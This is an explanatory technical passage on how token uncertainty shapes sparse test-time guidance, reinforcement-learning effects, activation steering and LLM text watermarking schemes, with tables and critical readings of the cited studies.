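Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More*, apply a gate to reasoning problems without training a value model. Their method, Minimal Test-Time Intervention, has the model predict an uncertain token twice. The first prediction uses the text as it stands. For the second, the program temporarily appends the words "OUTPUT ERROR". It then combines the two:

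score(v) = 1.5 × log p(v) − 0.5 × log n(v)

Here p(v) is the ordinary probability of token v and n(v) is its probability after the error message. The method lowers the probability of tokens that the error message makes more likely and raises the probability of the others. This is a form of classifier-free guidance, which researchers first developed for image generators.

Guidance affects uncertain tokens most. If the error message raises a token's odds by half, guidance multiplies its original odds by 0.82. A token at 50% falls to 45%, while one at 98% falls only to 97.6%. If the program always outputs the most likely token, guidance can change the text only where the token was at 50%. Yang and colleagues saw this pattern when they applied guidance to every token in a coding test. Most first choices stayed the same, and those that changed were mainly at high-entropy tokens.

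Guiding 21.8% of its tokens raised the average score of DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small reasoning model, from 61.7% to 71.0% on six tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics and coding, when the program always chose the likeliest token. About a third of the gain came from one science test, GPQA-Diamond, where the unguided model kept repeating itself and scored 29.3%. The other four models gained between 1.0 and 3.4 points at their best thresholds.

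Yang and colleagues also tested random sampling on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, with eight attempts at each. The last column below averages their results over all five thresholds they tried. All figures except the share of tokens are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | No guidance | Every token | Uncertain tokens, best threshold | Share of tokens guided | Uncertain tokens, average of five thresholds |
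|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 54.2 | 48.3 | 62.9 | 21.1% | 58.1 |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 71.3 | 1.4% | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.8 | 73.3 | 78.3 | 1.9% | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.3 | 75.4 | 81.7 | 8.2% | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.6 | 72.9 | 84.6 | 25.7% | 82.2 |

The paper highlights its largest gain, 11.25 points for Ling-mini-2.0, but that figure depends on picking the best of five thresholds after seeing the results. Each score is based on only 240 answers, with a standard error of up to about 3 points. At the highest threshold, Ling scored 5 points more than it did without guidance, even though guidance was applied to just 0.01% of its tokens, so that difference is probably mostly chance. The averages over all thresholds are more reliable and show gains of 1.8 to 6.6 points. Guiding every token lowered the scores of four of the five models, so sparse guidance has a clearer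 advantage over dense guidance here than in SIA.

A further test applied guidance to each group of tokens separately. Qwen3-8B scored 73.8% without guidance, 78.3% with guidance only at tokens with entropy above 1.5 (no unit given), and 71.7% with guidance only at the remaining tokens. Yang and colleagues conclude that intervening at predictable tokens is harmful. The 2.1-point drop is weak evidence of harm because it represents only five answers out of 240, but the 6.7-point gap between the two placements is more persuasive.

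The experiments did not compare the gate with a random one. It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the error message itself, because appending an irrelevant word such as "apple" also improved results over no guidance, though by less. The tests of different messages used DeepSeek-R1-7B with the most likely token chosen at each step. The model tended to repeat itself under those conditions, so almost any disturbance might have helped.

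The time savings are easier to establish. On five tests, Qwen3-14B took 4,547 seconds without guidance, 12,411 with guidance at every token, and 4,551 with guidance only at tokens whose entropy exceeded 1.0. Guiding only those tokens also gave the highest accuracy of the three.

### What reinforcement learning changes

An operator can use a model trained with reinforcement learning to find which tokens would be worth changing, though the training itself isn't steering in the sense used here because it permanently changes the model's parameters. Akgül and colleagues had base models write solutions to mathematics problems, always taking the most likely token. At each position, they checked which token the trained version ranked highest after the same text.

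| Base model and training algorithm | Positions with a different first choice | Entropy there, relative to unchanged positions | Average rank of the new choice in the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 2.1% | 7.6 times | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 1.0% | 8.3 times | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 4.1% | 9.4 times | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 2.3% | 12.6 times | 2.3 |

Most of the new top tokens were ones the base model had ranked just below its own top token. Only 0.01% to 0.12% of positions had a new top token from outside the base model's top five.

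Akgül and colleagues then generated text with the base model, replacing its token wherever the trained model ranked a different one highest. With this "oracle" correction, the base model's accuracy exactly matched the trained model's. They present this as evidence that these few tokens cause the whole improvement.

The match follows almost automatically from the procedure. At each token, either the two models agree or the researchers insert the trained model's choice. Because neither model samples at random, the result is the trained model's own solution, word for word, and it must get the same score. The only possible exceptions are the rare choices from outside the top five, if the procedure left those uncorrected. The experiment does show that few corrections are needed, about 20 in a solution of 1,000 tokens if the models disagree at 2% of positions.

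A second experiment is more informative because it could have failed. The researchers inserted the trained model's preferred token wherever the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2, without checking where the two models disagreed. They kept the base model's choices everywhere else, including any that the trained model would have changed. A single missed correction can change the rest of the solution.

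This gate replaced between 1.2% and 8.3% of the tokens. It matched the trained model's accuracy for one of the four pairs, Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, and came close with PPO. For the other two pairs, accuracy was well above the base model's but below the trained model's. High entropy therefore marks most of the places where a correction helps, but the corrections in this experiment still came from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning.

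Akgül and colleagues included a random control that tests the choice of token rather than the choice of positions. At the positions where the models disagreed, they inserted a random token from the base model's top 20. Accuracy was no better than the base model's and often worse, so it matters which token is inserted. To test the choice of positions, they would have had to insert the trained model's preferred tokens at random positions. If the models disagree at 2% of positions, a random gate covering 5% of the text would likely correct about one token in 1,000 and miss 95% of the disagreements.

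### Training on the uncertain tokens only

If reinforcement learning mainly changes uncertain tokens, training on those tokens alone may be enough. Wang and colleagues tested this with DAPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that generates several solutions to each problem and makes the tokens of correct solutions more likely. They ranked the tokens in each batch by entropy and used only the top 20% to update the model.

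Training only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy raised the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score on six mathematics tests to 70.7%, from 66.6% with ordinary training. The 14-billion model gained 3.0 points and the 8-billion model only 0.5. Wang and colleagues also trained the smallest model on the other 80% of tokens, with much worse results. Using 10% of tokens instead of 20% slightly lowered the scores of the two larger models and made little difference to the smallest.

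Training on the uncertain tokens also made solutions longer. Those of the 14-billion-parameter model averaged 7,628 tokens instead of 4,752, an increase of 60%. Wang and colleagues think that focusing on uncertain tokens encourages the model to explore more approaches, which would fit with longer solutions. However, some of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning, and the comparison can't show how much. The main experiments also don't include a version trained on a random 20% of tokens, which would show whether choosing tokens by entropy matters. The results with a Llama model were in the same direction, but both versions scored so low on the AIME problems that Wang and colleagues find these results less convincing.

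A later comparison found a smaller benefit. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and averaged two training runs. The model averaged 44.2% on six mathematics tests when trained on all tokens and 44.8% when trained on only the high-entropy tokens. Most of the difference came from AIME 2024, where the score rose from 28.0% to 31.9%. Their own method, which keeps all tokens but reduces the weight of those whose entropy is about to change sharply, averaged 48.6%.

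These figures are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, whose 8-billion-parameter model gained about as little. The large gains appeared only in bigger models, which Hao and colleagues did not test with this method. Hao and colleagues' mathematical analysis identifies a risk in emphasising uncertain tokens. Training usually makes a model more certain, and if this happens too quickly, the model stops trying new approaches. High-entropy tokens tend to change most in entropy at each update, so giving them extra weight can speed up the loss of variety once it has begun. In their experiments, two methods that assign this extra weight sped up the loss.

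Akgül and colleagues also trained models at uncertain tokens, but without a full reinforcement learning run. They collected 20 attempts at each of 50 problems that the base model sometimes solved. At high-entropy positions, they made tokens from correct attempts more likely and tokens from wrong attempts less likely, while keeping the model close to its original probabilities elsewhere. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 29.8% to 50.2%. A model that other researchers had trained from the same base with GRPO reached 49.6%. Akgül and colleagues' training cost $4, compared with an estimated $200 for GRPO. They don't report results for the same training on all tokens or on a random selection of tokens, so it is unknown how much targeting high-entropy tokens contributed to the improvement.

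### Steering a random half of the tokens

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, found a case where sparse steering doesn't have to choose its tokens carefully, even though the random gate failed in SIA. They steered a model's internal activations instead of its token probabilities, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features. For each target behaviour, they picked the ten features that best distinguished text with that behaviour from neutral text and combined them into one direction. They then shifted the activations along this direction in a single middle layer. Researchers usually do this at every token, but here they decided at random, separately for each token, whether to do it.

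Steering half the tokens of Llama-3.1-8B at random kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity achieved by steering every token. When the goal was to make the model's text more fearful or sad, keeping over 75% of the effect required steering 70% of the tokens. The results for a smaller model, Gemma-2 2B, show the contrast between the tasks more fully. The figures are changes in the probability that a classifier assigned to toxicity or fear.

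| Chance of steering each token | Reduction in toxicity | Increase in fear |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 30% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 50% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 70% | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 90% | 0.263 | 0.251 |

Steering half the tokens gave 90% of the highest setting's toxicity reduction but only 43% of its increase in fear. The toxicity result in Llama is therefore a favourable case rather than a general rule.

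Toxicity can't fall below zero, which probably explains some of the difference. In one of the paper's examples, the unsteered continuation had a toxicity probability of 0.17. Steering every token reduced it to about 0.0001, and so did steering half of them. When steering half the tokens removes nearly all the toxicity, steering the rest can't reduce it much further. Fear had much more room to increase.

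In Gemma's toxicity test, text also became more repetitive and less fluent as the share of steered tokens rose. Eshraghi and colleagues found that the best steering strength tended to be higher when they steered fewer tokens, so an operator can partly make up for fewer interventions with stronger ones. They kept the strength fixed when comparing different shares, so the table may understate how well sparse steering can work.

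### Why random placement works in one case and fails in another

The three studies with random controls did not randomise the same thing:

| Study | What the researchers chose at random | What they kept the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | The tokens to steer | The value model | Worse than the entropy gate |
| Akgül and colleagues | The replacement token | The positions | No better than the base model |
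| Eshraghi and colleagues | The tokens to steer | The direction of the shift | Most of the effect on toxicity remained |

The most likely explanation is how long an intervention lasts and whether it has to suit the token where it occurs. SIA changes the probabilities for a single draw. If the sampler then picks the token it would have picked anyway, the intervention has no effect. This usually happens at predictable tokens, so a random gate wastes many of its interventions.

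A replacement token has a lasting effect because it stays in the text and everything after it depends on it. This helps only if the token is right for its position. Inserting "therefore" where a solution needs "however" can lead the model to a wrong conclusion.

A shift in the activations can also affect later text without changing the current token. In a transformer, the type of network behind these models, each new token draws on stored information about earlier ones. Steering one token in a middle layer changes what the later layers store for it, and later unsteered tokens can use that information. Because the shift is the same everywhere, any random half of the tokens pushes the text in the same direction as the other half, so no particular token has to be included. Once the text has turned to a frightening subject, the words already written help keep it there.

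Eshraghi and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, as they could have by steering one token and measuring how quickly the effect fades. A second method in their paper offers some indirect support. They steered a block of tokens at the start of some responses and left the other responses unsteered. Steering 64-token blocks in about 90% of Gemma's responses, or 53% of all tokens, reduced toxicity by 0.232 and increased fear by 0.135. Steering a random 49% of tokens reduced toxicity by 0.237 and increased fear by 0.108. The two methods' results differ by no more than the variation they report, so placement made little difference when about half the tokens were steered.

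With about 28% of tokens steered, though, steering in blocks of 32 tokens at the start reduced toxicity by 0.230, compared with 0.193 for random placement. A lasting effect could also explain this, since steering early leaves more text for it to influence. So some placements may be better than others even when the steering direction is constant.

The coin-flip study did not include an entropy gate, so it can't show whether steering at uncertain tokens works better than steering at random ones. In the same group's *Right Token, Right Time*, an entropy gate performed worse than gates that track the target behaviour. For activation steering, a model's uncertainty about the next word may therefore matter less than whether its text has already begun to drift from the behaviour the operator wants.

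## How does a watermark use the model's uncertainty?

A watermarking program uses a secret key to choose which possible next words to favour at each point. The favoured words look arbitrary to a reader, but someone with the key can count them. If a text contains far more of them than chance would produce, it probably came from the watermarked model. This works only where several next words were plausible, so a watermark depends on uncertain tokens even without a gate to select them.

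Some watermarks raise the probabilities of the favoured tokens, while others replace only the sampler's random numbers.

### Green lists

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, raise the probabilities. For each new token, their program does the following:

1. It combines the previous token with the key to produce a seed.
2. It uses the seed to split the vocabulary at random into a green list, with a share γ of all tokens, and a red list.
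3. It adds a constant δ to the score of every green token.
4. It draws the next token from the new probabilities.

The split depends on the previous token, so a word can be green in one place and red in another. To check a text, the detector recreates each split and counts the green tokens, G. A text of T tokens written without the key should have about γT of them. The z-score measures how far the count is from that figure, in standard deviations:

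z = (G − γT) / √(T × γ × (1 − γ))

In one example with γ = 0.25, 28 of a passage's 36 tokens were green, compared with the 9 expected by chance. The z-score was above 7, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimated the probability of this happening by chance at about 6 in 100 trillion. They usually set the detection threshold at a z-score of 4, which ordinary text should exceed only about 3 times in 100,000.

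A simpler version of the scheme bans red tokens. Sixteen tokens are then enough for detection, but the model can't write "Obama" after "Barack" when "Obama" is red. Adding δ to the green scores instead mostly avoids this problem. If "Obama" has a probability of 99.9% and δ is 2, its probability stays above 99% even when "Obama" is red and every alternative is green.

The watermark is weak at tokens where the model is nearly certain. Suppose half the vocabulary is green, δ is 2, and the model is choosing between two tokens. Half the time, both have the same colour and the watermark changes nothing. The other half of the time, one is green and one is red. If the model was split 50/50, the watermark then raises the green token's probability to 88%. Averaged over all the ways the two tokens can be coloured, the model writes a green token 69% of the time instead of 50%. If the model was split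 98/2, that average is only 53%.

The method can also distort the text. In the 98/2 choice, the unlikely token's probability rises from 2% to 4.3% when averaged over all splits, while a 50/50 choice stays at 50/50. Kirchenbauer and colleagues likewise find that the watermark doesn't affect quality when the model is completely certain or completely undecided, and affects it most in between.

### Spike entropy

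Kirchenbauer and colleagues proved a lower limit on the number of green tokens, using a measure they call spike entropy:

S = Σ p(v) / (1 + c × p(v))

The constant c depends on γ and δ, and is 0.76 when γ is 0.5 and δ is 2. Like token entropy, S is lowest when one token has all the probability and highest when the probability is evenly spread. With these settings it ranges from 0.57 to almost 1. The expected number of green tokens is then at least

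0.88 × T × (average S)

At the minimum of 0.57, this is half the tokens, as many as expected by chance. Each position's contribution therefore depends on how uncertain the model was there.

The researchers tested the formula with OPT-1.3B, a small model that Meta released in 2022, by having it continue news articles for about 200 tokens. The average spike entropy was 0.807, the value for an even choice among slightly more than three tokens. The formula predicts at least 142 green tokens, and the actual average was 159.5. Detection required about 128. The detector caught 98.4% of the texts, and all the texts it missed were in the quarter with the lowest spike entropy.

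The failures were mostly texts that the model had memorised or that followed a template. One was a near copy of a sports article, with a spike entropy of 0.58 and a z-score of −1.13. Another was an ice hockey report full of dates and times in a fixed format. In both cases the model had little choice of words, so the watermark could hardly affect the text.

### Replacing the random numbers

In the autumn of 2022, Aaronson realised that a watermark doesn't have to change the probabilities at all, and later explained the method on the podcast AXRP (2023). It is often called the Gumbel method, after a probability distribution. A keyed function takes each candidate together with the four tokens before it and produces a number r between 0 and 1. These numbers look random to anyone without the key. The sampler then picks the candidate with the highest value of

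r^(1/p)

where p is the candidate's probability according to the model.

Suppose "gray" and "overcast" each have a probability of 50%, and the key gives them r values of 0.6 and 0.9. Squaring these gives 0.36 and 0.81, so the sampler picks "overcast". If "gray" instead has a probability of 98% and "overcast" 2%, the same r values give 0.59 and 0.005, so the sampler picks "gray". "Overcast" would then need an r of about 0.99 or higher to win.

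For a user without the key, each token still appears with its original probability. Suppose there are two candidates and the first has probability p. The first wins if r₂ is below r₁^((1−p)/p). Because r₂ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of this is r₁^((1−p)/p). Averaged over all values of r₁, this chance is exactly p.

The detector recalculates r for every token in the text and adds up ln(1/(1 − r)). Ordinary text scores 1 per token on average. Watermarked text scores higher because the sampler tends to pick tokens with a high r, but only where more than one token was possible. When one token has all the probability, the sampler picks it whatever its r is, so its average score is also 1.

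The table below compares the two methods for an imaginary text in which every token is the same kind of two-way choice. The green-list columns assume γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The token counts are the lengths at which the average text would score four standard deviations above chance.

| Probabilities | Green tokens | Length needed, green list | Gumbel score per token | Length needed, Gumbel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
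| 50% / 50% | 69% | 110 | 1.50 | 64 |
| 90% / 10% | 61% | 340 | 1.26 | 250 |
| 98% / 2% | 53% | 3,900 | 1.08 | 2,300 |
| 100% / 0% | 50% | No length is enough | 1.00 | No length is enough |

With either method, a text made of 98/2 choices has to be about 36 times as long as one made of 50/50 choices. Aaronson proved more generally that the required length grows with the inverse square of the average entropy, so halving the entropy roughly quadruples the length. His example of a hopeless case is a list of the first 200 prime numbers, where the model can vary only the spacing and formatting.

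### Tournament sampling in Gemini

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text also works by changing how the sampler draws. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes it as a knockout tournament. In a version with three rounds, the sampler draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, possibly with repeats. A keyed function gives each token a 0 or a 1, based on the four tokens before it. The candidates are compared in pairs, the one with the higher number advances, and a coin flip settles ties. The second and third rounds use new keyed numbers, and the final winner goes into the text. The detector averages these numbers over all tokens and rounds, and for ordinary text the average should be 0.5.

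A match can favour the watermark only if its two candidates differ. In the first round, two draws from a 50/50 choice differ half the time, which raises the winner's average number from 0.5 to 0.625. Two draws from a 98/2 choice differ only about 4% of the time, so the average rises only to 0.51. Each round also uses up some of the entropy, so later rounds add less evidence. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds.

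Matching candidates in pairs leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Without the key, either of two different tokens is equally likely to win, so the winner is a random draw from the model. This fails with three candidates in a match. If they are "gray", "gray" and "overcast", a random draw would pick "gray" 67% of the time, but the match picks it only 58%, because both copies of "gray" get the same number. Dathathri and colleagues offer larger matches as an option for operators who will accept some loss of quality for a stronger watermark.

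They tested the version with pairs on live traffic to Gemini, Google's chatbot, by sending a random share of queries to a watermarked model. Across about 20 million responses, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Such ratings could miss a subtle loss of quality, but a smaller test, in which people compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side, also found no significant difference in correctness, helpfulness or three other qualities. Watermarking made a smaller Google model 0.57% slower.

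SynthID-Text was easier to detect than the Gumbel method in texts of the same length, especially when entropy was low. Google then introduced it in Gemini, which the researchers believe was the first large-scale use of a text watermark.

### When can a watermark be undetectable?

A watermark can be noticeable even if it keeps each token's probability unchanged on average. With a fixed key, the same preceding tokens always produce the same keyed numbers. If a user sends the same prompt a hundred times to a model with a Gumbel watermark, the answers will be suspiciously similar.

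Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, set a stricter standard. They call a watermark undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the watermarked model from the original, even if the algorithm can submit many prompts of its choice. Their method begins each response with ordinary random sampling and adds up the surprisal of the tokens drawn, a total they call the empirical entropy. When this total reaches a set number of bits, λ, the program uses the text so far as a seed for the keyed numbers that determine the rest. A beginning with λ bits of surprisal had a probability of at most 1 in 2^λ, so with a large λ the same seed will almost never occur twice. The text doesn't mark where the seed ends, so the detector tries every possible beginning.

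To simplify the mathematics, Christ and colleagues convert each token into a series of binary choices. Each watermarked choice raises the expected detection score by exactly its entropy in nats. This extra score has to stand out against random variation, which grows with the square root of the length L. Their proof therefore guarantees detection only if the response has an empirical entropy of at least

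(4 / ln 2) × λ × √L

A response four times as long needs only twice as much entropy in total, or half as much per choice, which agrees with Aaronson's rule. But the guarantee is very conservative. With λ = 128, a common security level in cryptography, it would require over half a million binary choices even if each were a fair coin flip.

Any undetectable watermark can only mark responses with enough entropy. If a response has an empirical entropy of at most t bits, its probability is at least 1 in 2^t, so there can be at most 2^t such responses, or eight when t = 3. A user who can query both the original and the watermarked model could send the same prompt a few thousand times to each and compare how often each answer appears. A watermark that marked these eight answers would have to make some of them more common and others rarer, and the user would notice. With t = 100, the same comparison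 would take far too many queries.

A watermark needs enough entropy in the particular response, not just a high average over all responses. Christ and colleagues construct a model that nearly always gives the same short reply but occasionally produces a long random string. If the string has 10,000 random bits and appears 1% of the time, the average entropy is over 100 bits, but 99% of responses still have too little entropy to watermark.

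*Entropy-Guided Watermarking for LLMs* (Cai, Ding and Tao, 2025) gives the extreme example of a request for Shakespeare's most famous saying, to which the best answer is "To be, or not to be". Changing a word would spoil the quotation, and if the detector treated the unchanged line as watermarked, it would also flag people who quote the line themselves. The line therefore has to remain unmarked, although a long essay around it could still carry a watermark.

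Undetectability also makes it harder to protect the watermark against editing. The scheme of Christ and colleagues needs a long unbroken stretch of the original text for detection. When Cai and colleagues paraphrased its output with a small model, detection fell from 0.98 to 0.35, where 0.5 is chance. Mazor, Morgan and Pass prove in *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* that an undetectable watermark can survive random substitution of almost half the tokens, under a standard type of cryptographic assumption. Earlier schemes with comparable protection needed many tokens whose entropy grew with vocabulary size. Their scheme needs only about 1 bit of entropy at a fixed share of the tokens, provided the text is long enough. Roughly a fifth of the tokens probably reached that level in the mathematical working that Wang and colleagues measured. The result is still theoretical, and random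 substitutions are easier to survive than changes chosen to remove the watermark.

### Quality, keys and more certain models

A green list lowers the quality of individual texts because it makes some unlikely words more common. The operator controls the size of this loss by setting δ. Methods that replace the random numbers avoid this loss, but they can make different responses to the same prompt more alike. Dathathri and colleagues found this effect with both SynthID-Text and the Gumbel method. A user could notice it only by asking for several answers to the same prompt, as in brainstorming.

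Both kinds of detector need the key and the text, split into the same tokens. Neither needs the prompt, the model or its probabilities, so checking a text takes little compute. Publishing the key would let anyone run the check. But as Aaronson points out on AXRP, it would also let people edit a text until the watermark disappeared, or forge the watermark to blame the company for text its model never generated.

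Both methods weaken as the model becomes more certain. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models tend to have lower entropy, and that training on human feedback can reduce it further. The operator of a green list can compensate by raising δ, but this lowers the quality of the text. A green list can even mark text when the program always picks the highest-scoring token, because δ can change which token scores highest. Gumbel and paired tournament sampling cannot mark text generated this way, because there is no random draw to replace. If the probabilities must stay unchanged, the main remedy for low entropy is a longer text.

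Some tasks also leave any model little freedom in what it writes. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (Le, Ritter and Goyal, 2026) tested a green list on German-to-English translation and news summaries. With settings that preserved quality, the detector found only 37% of the watermarked translations and 30% of the summaries. The translations were single sentences, and their short length was probably part of the reason so few were detected.

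The paper's own method, SeqMark, marks whole sentences. It samples several likely sentences, uses the key to divide their range of meanings into accepted and rejected regions, and draws new sentences until one is accepted. It detected 77% of the marked translations and all the marked summaries, and marking slightly reduced translation quality. However, about a fifth of the texts it flagged were written by people, which is far too many to justify accusing a student of cheating.

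SeqMark's advantage over token-by-token methods probably comes from using the text's entropy more efficiently, which requires generating extra sentences. Le and colleagues argue that token-by-token methods miss much of the entropy of whole sentences. That can't be the full explanation, because token entropies, summed over each text and averaged over many sampled texts, equal the entropy of the whole sequence.

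### Deployed watermarks in 2026

Google made SynthID-Text open source in October 2024 (Axios, *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool*, 2024). OpenAI had a prototype of the Gumbel method by early 2023 but did not release it. In his October 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson says the company feared customers would dislike watermarking and switch to a competitor. Google had deployed something very similar by then, but gave few people access to its detector.

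The European Union's AI Act has since changed the incentives by requiring providers to make generated text identifiable by machine. On October 5, 2026, OpenAI announced a watermark for text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026). The company planned to introduce the watermark in the EU over the following weeks. It also planned to offer it to API customers worldwide, according to Sharma's *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* (2026). Researchers get access to the detector first. The Verge, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), reported that OpenAI says its method, textGrain, "matched or exceeded" SynthID, and that Anthropic's watermark is based on SynthID.

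*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages when set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked ones. The green-list detector caught 98.4% at the same length, with a far stricter limit on false alarms. The models, texts and methods differ, but lower entropy in current models could explain part of the gap.

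The drop to 17% after editing is large, but some drop is expected. In the Gumbel method and SynthID-Text, each token's keyed numbers depend on that token and the four before it. If someone replaces a random quarter of the tokens, only 0.75⁵, or about 24%, of these five-token groups remain intact.

Even without editing, the share of flags that are wrong can be much higher than the detector's 1% false positive rate. Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 short essays, of which 100 carry the watermark. At OpenAI's reported rates, the detector would flag 80 of those and 9 of the other 900, so about one flag in ten would be wrong. If the students had changed a quarter of the words, it would flag only 17 of the watermarked essays but still 9 of the others, so about one flag in three would be wrong.

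## Should a watermark skip the predictable tokens?

Suppose a model writes 200 tokens with a green list that covers half the vocabulary. At 40 of these tokens the model was uncertain, and the watermark turns 88% of them green, which is what δ = 2 achieves when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The other 160 were predictable and come out green half the time, as they would in any text. The detector finds about 115 green tokens, or 15.2 more than the 100 it expects by chance. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.25), or 7.07, so

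z = 15.2 / 7.07 = 2.1

If the detector scores only the 40 uncertain tokens, it finds about 35 green ones and expects 20. The surplus is still 15.2, but the standard deviation falls to √(40 × 0.25), or 3.16:

z = 15.2 / 3.16 = 4.8

About one ordinary text in 60 would reach the first score by chance, and fewer than one in a million would reach the second. The predictable tokens add chance variation to the count but no evidence of a watermark.

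Dropping tokens doesn't always improve detection. The z-score is proportional to the average surplus per scored token times the square root of the number of scored tokens. A detector that keeps a fifth of the tokens therefore gains only if the average surplus rises by a factor of more than √5, or about 2.2. In the example it rises fivefold. If the threshold is too high, the detector discards tokens that carry evidence.

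A watermark can also skip predictable tokens during generation, which helps avoid damaging the text. A green list sometimes pushes the model into choosing an unlikely word. This may break a computer program, though it usually does little harm to an essay.

### Marking source code

SWEET, the method in *Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023), skips predictable tokens during both generation and detection. It computes the entropy before each token and adds δ to the green tokens' scores only if the entropy is above a threshold. The detector recomputes the entropies and counts green tokens only at positions above the same threshold. In one of the paper's examples, the correct token after "return" was "sum", which was on the red list. With an ordinary green-list watermark, the model wrote "mean" instead, and the program failed.

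Code is also difficult to watermark because it is often short. Lee and colleagues tested StarCoder, an open-weight coding model, on three sets of Python problems whose human-written solutions averaged 57 tokens. They tried many values of γ and δ, and for each watermark reported the best detection they could get while losing roughly 10% of the programs that would otherwise have passed their tests. The detection score below runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect. The last column gives results when false alarms are allowed on up to 5% of human-written programs.

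| Problems | Tokens marked | Programs that pass | Detection score | Marked programs detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | None | 33.4% | – | – |
| HumanEval | All | 29.6% | 0.822 | 40.2% |
| HumanEval | Uncertain | 32.6% | 0.943 | 83.5% |
| MBPP | None | 37.8% | – | – |
| MBPP | All | 34.5% | 0.718 | 17.8% |
| MBPP | Uncertain | 33.8% | 0.873 | 59.0% |
| DS-1000 | None | 26.3% | – | – |
| DS-1000 | All | 23.9% | 0.627 | 15.2% |
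| DS-1000 | Uncertain | 23.7% | 0.815 | 38.4% |

SWEET improves the trade-off between quality and detection but doesn't remove it. Reaching a detection score of 0.9 on DS-1000 lowered the pass rate to 18.8% with SWEET and to 8.6% with the ordinary green list. Results were similar in C++, but in Java the ordinary green list detected slightly more programs at the 10% allowance. The researchers picked the settings after seeing the results, which inflates the absolute figures for both methods more than it affects the comparison.

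Lee and colleagues also tested a watermark that leaves the probabilities unchanged, related to the Gumbel method, but it was not a good alternative. At the low temperature normally used for code, its detection score stayed below 0.55. Increasing the temperature to 1 raised the score to about 0.74 but cut the HumanEval pass rate to 19.3%.

As the entropy threshold rose, the pass rate approached that of the unwatermarked model, while detection first improved and then declined, as the square-root rule predicts. The comparison of settings used a threshold of 1.2, probably in nats, which is the entropy of a choice among about 3.3 equally likely tokens.

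### Weighting tokens instead of dropping them

A threshold gives the same weight to a token just above it as to one where the model had no idea what came next. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method*, replace the threshold with a weight W for each token. Their detector, EWD, computes

z = (sum of W over green tokens − γ × sum of W) / √(γ × (1 − γ) × sum of W²)

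In the simplest version, a token's weight W is its spike entropy minus the lowest possible spike entropy, so a fully predictable token has a weight of zero.

EWD's weights maximize the expected z-score if every token's chance of being green equals the lower limit that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proved. The expected z-score is highest when each token's weight is proportional to the amount by which its chance of being green exceeds γ. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the lower limit is 0.88 × S, where S is the token's spike entropy. That exceeds γ by 0.88 × (S − 0.57), which is 0.88 times EWD's weight.

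Lu and colleagues estimated how often detectors would miss a watermarked 200-token text with mostly predictable tokens. At a z-score threshold of 2, the ordinary detector would miss 84% of such texts. SWEET's detector, which would count only 24 of the tokens, would miss 42%, and EWD would miss 33%.

They then applied all three detectors to the same StarCoder programs, in which every token carried the ordinary green-list watermark. The table shows the share of watermarked programs that each detector found at two false positive rates.

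| Detector | HumanEval, 1% | HumanEval, 5% | MBPP, 1% | MBPP, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens count equally | 33.1% | 41.4% | 11.5% | 34.8% |
| Only uncertain tokens count (SWEET) | 45.5% | 66.7% | 40.9% | 65.0% |
| Weighted by entropy (EWD) | 46.6% | 69.2% | 56.7% | 74.4% |

Because the texts were identical, this experiment measures only the benefit at detection. Most of the improvement came from ignoring predictable tokens, and the weights added between 1 and 16 percentage points. On news articles of about 200 tokens, the ordinary detector found 98.5% of the watermarked texts at a 1% false positive rate, which left at most 1.5 percentage points to gain. EWD also does not protect the code from the watermark, because the generator still marks every token.

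### Recomputing the entropy

Unlike an ordinary green-list detector, SWEET and EWD need the entropy at each token. To get it exactly, the detector has to rerun the model that wrote the text on the original prompt. Someone checking a suspicious text often has neither the model nor the prompt. Without the prompt, the entropies can change a great deal. For example, a function name specified in the prompt becomes uncertain when the prompt is missing.

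Lu and colleagues measured this loss by replacing each MBPP prompt with a general instruction to generate a solution. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of watermarked texts found with the share of flags that were correct. At a 5% false positive rate, EWD's F1 score fell from 0.830 to 0.600, and SWEET's from 0.765 to 0.580. The ordinary detector stayed at 0.498 because it doesn't use the prompt, so EWD lost about 70% of its lead over it. The checker may well know the prompt in an exam or a programming assignment, but elsewhere relying on the prompt is a serious weakness.

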